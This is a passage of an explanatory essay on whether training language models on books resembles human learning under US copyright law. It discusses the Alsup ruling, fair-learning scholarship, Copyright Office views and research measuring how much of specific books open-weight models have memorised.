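Stein had not ruled by 20 November, when Kang described the briefs. The news publishers' case differs from the one Alsup decided, because Chhabria thought that AI might harm the market for news more than the market for novels. Stein might not have to choose between the two judges, because the plaintiffs' dilution argument would fail under either judge's view if their evidence of lost sales proves as weak as the evidence against Meta.

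## Does a model learn from books as a person does, and should copyright law care?

The Authors Guild told Publishers Weekly in June 2025 that Alsup's analogy to human learning was "fundamentally flawed." It said that people who learn from books "don't make digital copies of every book they read and store them forever." The Guild also objected to the commercial purpose and the scale of Anthropic's copying.

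Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Alsup's comparison, because Anthropic kept books permanently in its library, which he judged separately from training. But training also requires copies, so the Guild's point about copying still needs an answer.

People on both sides tend to confuse the factual question of whether a model learns as a person does with the legal question of whether that matters under copyright law. A real difference or similarity between models and people may not matter to a court. A computer plainly doesn't enjoy novels, but a person can infringe a novel's copyright without enjoying it. A student with a photocopied textbook learns just as her classmates do, but she may still have infringed its copyright.

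Technology companies compared models with human learners well before Alsup did. Meta told the U.S. Copyright Office that "the process behind Generative AI is similar to human learning." The Office rejected the argument in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training* in May 2025, a month before Alsup's order.

### Making copies in order to learn

Copyright owners control the copying, adaptation, distribution and public performance or display of their works, but not reading. A person can therefore learn from a book without doing anything that needs permission, but a developer can't train a model on it that way, because a computer has to copy the book to process it.

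The law professor Brauneis (2024), in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, found "no blanket fair use defense" for people who copy in order to learn. He imagines photocopying a library's copy of a novel by Rachel Louise Snyder, one of the authors suing OpenAI, so that he can reread it for inspiration. He would infringe even if he could truthfully swear that nothing he wrote would ever resemble her book.

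Universities can copy more, though not much more. When three publishers sued Georgia State University over 48 excerpts that it had copied for students, the court allowed 37 and rejected 11. It ruled that copying one chapter, 6.25% of a book, was fair use, but that copying two chapters making up 12.5% of another book was not. It also rejected the copying of 1.58% of a research handbook, largely because the handbook's publisher had an established market for licensing excerpts. The university never argued that it could copy a whole book.

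The Copyright Office took the same position. It wrote that fair use would not let someone copy a whole library for her own education, and that the law should not permit more copying "simply because it is done by a computer."

Lemley and Casey give the best reply in *Fair Learning* (2021). A person can get the facts and ideas out of a book by reading it, but a machine can get them only by copying the whole book. If the law forbids that copy, the copyright owner controls material that copyright is supposed to leave free. Lemley and Casey would therefore presume, under the first fair use factor, that copying is fair when its purpose is to learn the unprotected parts. A self-driving car, for instance, needs photographs of stop signs but has no use for the photographer's choice of lighting.

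Lemley and Casey would extend the principle to people. In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, an appeals court held that an oil company's scientists could not rely on fair use when they photocopied journal articles for their files. Lemley and Casey think this was plausibly fair learning, since the scientists wanted the data, not the prose. Their consistency matters because critics have also argued from machines to people. The University of Akron's *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can’t You?* describes a paper arguing that any excuse for a machine's copying applies more strongly to a person, who remembers less and can't write hundreds of novels a minute. Lemley and Casey could accept much of that argument.

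Their argument is weaker for machines that write. They said the fair use question becomes "much tougher" when a developer trains a system to make songs in the style of Ariana Grande, because the developer wants the expression itself and the results may compete with the originals. They thought such training might still be fair, since people learn literature by reciting poems, but they did not commit to that view. The same difficulty may apply to Claude, because it writes prose and Alsup accepted that Anthropic chose books for the quality of their writing.

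Lemley and Casey supposed that a language system only needed to see "how words are sequenced in ordinary conversation." In response to this kind of argument, the Copyright Office pointed out that current models train on very long texts and absorb how writers select and arrange words across whole documents, which it called "the essence of linguistic expression." That seems right for novels but has less force for scientific papers, where an MIT (2026) white paper also compares machine learning with a person's reading.

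### How much does a model retain?

The Copyright Office contrasted people, who keep "only imperfect impressions" of what they read, with AI training, which involves "perfect copies". This compares the wrong things, because the perfect copies are in the training data, and the nearest counterpart to a reader's memory is the finished model.

Defenders say the model keeps no such copies. The R Street Institute's *Copyright AI Training and Innovation* compares training to reading many books for their grammar, plot structure and style rather than memorising them. LLRX's *Fair Use in the Age of AI*, a defence written after the order, says models take in books as students do, "to learn from them, not to recite them". Even Brauneis accepts that a model and a human memory may both hold mostly patterns.

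Researchers can test this. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation book by book. (The second author is the Lemley of *Fair Learning*.) Their method works as follows:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from a book and split it into two halves of 50.
2. Give the model the first half and calculate the probability, *p*, that it would produce the second half exactly. This is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, each calculated from everything before it: *p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀.
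3. Count the second half as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1%, or one try in a thousand.
4. Move ten characters along and repeat to the end of the book.
5. Work out what share of the book's characters fall inside at least one extracted passage. The researchers call this coverage.

A 0.1% threshold is demanding, since a model that gave every token a 90% chance would still produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. As a check, the researchers ran the test on books published after the models' training had ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold. In one of those novels, the most likely passage had about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being produced.

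The researchers tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The books came from Books3, the pirated collection that Anthropic's Ben Mann had also downloaded. The researchers picked half at random and chose the rest deliberately, including famous titles, obscure ones and books by the authors suing Meta.

The table gives coverage for two of the books at thresholds stricter than 0.1%. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta.

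| Model and book | *p* at least 1% | *p* at least 10% | *p* at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
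| Pythia 12B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but there were exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but practically all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*. When the researchers prompted it with "Mr. and Mrs. D", it produced a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page *Harry Potter* book.

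Low figures may also be underestimates. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in the same model rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the researchers used prompts of 800 tokens instead of 50.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting books from production language models* that commercial chatbots can also reproduce long stretches of copyrighted books, and occasionally almost a whole book, despite their safeguards.

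### What does the evidence change?

Cooper and colleagues' findings are consistent with Alsup's ruling. He assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word, which is more than the researchers found for most books, and he still ruled that training was fair use. The researchers say their work does not address whether training is fair use.

The evidence is a bigger problem for the defences from LLRX and the R Street Institute. Their description fits *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B but not *Harry Potter* in the same model. The evidence also shows how a later plaintiff might succeed. Alsup relied on the fact that nobody had alleged that Claude gave users infringing text, and an author whose book a model has largely memorised may be able to allege this.

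Alsup compared Anthropic's filters with the limits Google placed on its book search. The court in the Google case rejected the argument that hackers might steal Google's scans. Cooper and colleagues point out that people can recover some books from a language model itself, though they doubt many will bother when there are easier ways to pirate a book.

The model itself may also be a copy. Nobody treats a person's memory as a copy, however good it is, but a model is a file that its developer can duplicate and distribute. Users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from one website 105,029 times in May 2025. If the file contains *Harry Potter*, each download may have distributed a copy of the book. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude for download, so this argument poses less legal risk to it than to Meta.

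American courts have not so far been receptive to the idea that text memorised inside a model can infringe. A German court accepted it in GEMA v. OpenAI, but that ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote in January 2026. Authors would also find it hard to bring such claims as a group, because memorisation varies so much from book to book, even among books by one writer.

Brauneis argues that retention might matter because the freedom to read rests on the assumption that people forget most of what they read and can read only so much. If everyone had near-perfect memory, hearing a song once would be almost as good as owning the recording, and legislators would probably not have left private listening free. He estimates that a person would need about 76,000 years to read the 10 trillion words on which OpenAI apparently trained GPT-4 in three months.

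Alsup's imagined reader who memorises the classics is only a partial answer. The law can tolerate a few people with extraordinary memories because they do little harm to authors, but legislators might have written different rules if such memories were common.

### Who gains from the reading?

The commercial purposes the Guild complains about don't by themselves distinguish a model from a human reader. Reading is part of how novelists earn a living, and the Copyright Office acknowledges that critics and news reporters often make fair use of works for profit.

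Brauneis makes a more careful version of this argument. Authors who let people read their work for free usually hope the reader will do something in return, such as buy the next book, come to a concert, click on an advertisement or change her mind about a public issue. To do any of this, the reader must be able to feel something about the work, remember it and act on it. A model in training does none of these things, so the author gains neither money nor reputation.

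This argument is a little too broad, because someone who borrows a novel, dislikes it and never mentions it again also gives the author nothing, yet she needs no permission. Brauneis also accepts that generative AI benefits the people who use it. Lemley and Casey add that developers can't realistically license millions of works from thousands of owners, so a ban would deprive the public of the technology without getting authors paid. That point was more persuasive in 2021, before HarperCollins and Wiley made licensing deals with AI companies. Those deals suggest that developers can obtain at least some books in bulk.

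Brauneis exposes a tension in the case for the AI companies. Anthropic told the Copyright Office that it used works for statistical analysis "unrelated to any expressive purpose of the work." The more accurate that description is, the less training resembles reading a novel. It is therefore awkward for a defender to argue both that training is analysis and that it is like reading.

### Defending training without the comparison

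The Copyright Office rejected the human-learning argument but concluded that training a general model on a large, varied collection "will often be transformative." It reasoned that such a model can translate emails or correct grammar, which are different purposes from those of novels.

The Office treated how transformative training is as a matter of degree. Training is most transformative when the model is for research, or for a task such as content moderation that doesn't replace the original works. It is least transformative when the model is built to generate close copies. Training on one kind of work to produce more for the same audience falls in between and is "at best, modestly transformative." A company that trained a model on thrillers to sell thrillers would therefore do worse under the Office's approach than Anthropic did under Alsup's, whether or not models learn as people do.

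Edward Lee's defense of training also doesn't depend on comparing models to people. In his Senate testimony, Lee (2025) agreed with Alsup and Chhabria that training has a highly transformative purpose, which he described as developing a new technology. He makes the same case at length in his article *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (2025).

Critics of the order have nevertheless focused on the comparison. The Copyright Alliance, in *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd*, accused the court of "anthropomorphizing AI" and quoted the schoolchildren line as an example, though Alsup's passages about readers would have been a better one. *Training on Trial* (Bruni, 2026) has a section on the limits of the human-learning analogy.

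*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) calls the order "startling" and treats the comparison with a human author as dicta. That is debatable, because Alsup used the comparison to answer one of the plaintiffs' arguments about the purpose of training, even if his other grounds might have been enough without it.

### One textbook, two students and a model

Suppose Ruth buys a biology textbook and studies it until she can recite whole chapters. Paul borrows the library's copy and photocopies all of it. A company buys a copy, scans it, destroys the paper copy and trains a model on the scan along with many other texts. Ruth and Paul then each write a study guide, and the model generates one. None of the guides copies the textbook's wording.

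| Step | Ruth buys and remembers | Paul photocopies | The company trains a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the book | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Copying the text | Makes no copy | Infringes | Fair use, on Alsup's reasoning |
| Retaining the text | Her memory is not a copy | Keeps an infringing copy | Unsettled if the model has memorised it |
| Producing the new guide | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
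| Publishing whole chapters of the textbook instead | Infringes | Infringes | Infringes |

Paul learned biology the same way Ruth did, and his guide is as lawful as hers. He infringed because he copied a book that he would otherwise have had to buy or keep borrowing.

The company made many more copies than Paul did. Alsup's reasoning would excuse the scan because it replaced a paper copy the company had bought, and the training copies because they served a new purpose. A judge who accepted market dilution might also weigh the textbook sales lost to the model's guides.

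The Authors Guild thinks Alsup was wrong about scanning. It cites Capitol Records v. ReDigi and Hachette v. Internet Archive, in which courts refused to treat a change of format as transformative, and notes that authors sell print, electronic and audio rights separately. If the Guild is right, the company infringed when it scanned the textbook, before any training began.

Suppose that Paul had bought the textbook, scanned it for himself and thrown the paper copy away. On Alsup's reasoning he would probably be safe too, and he and the company would hold identical files. Paul could just read his, but the company would have to copy its file again to train the model. It would defend those copies by arguing that a language model serves a different purpose from a biology textbook, and it could argue this even if the model's learning were nothing like a student's.
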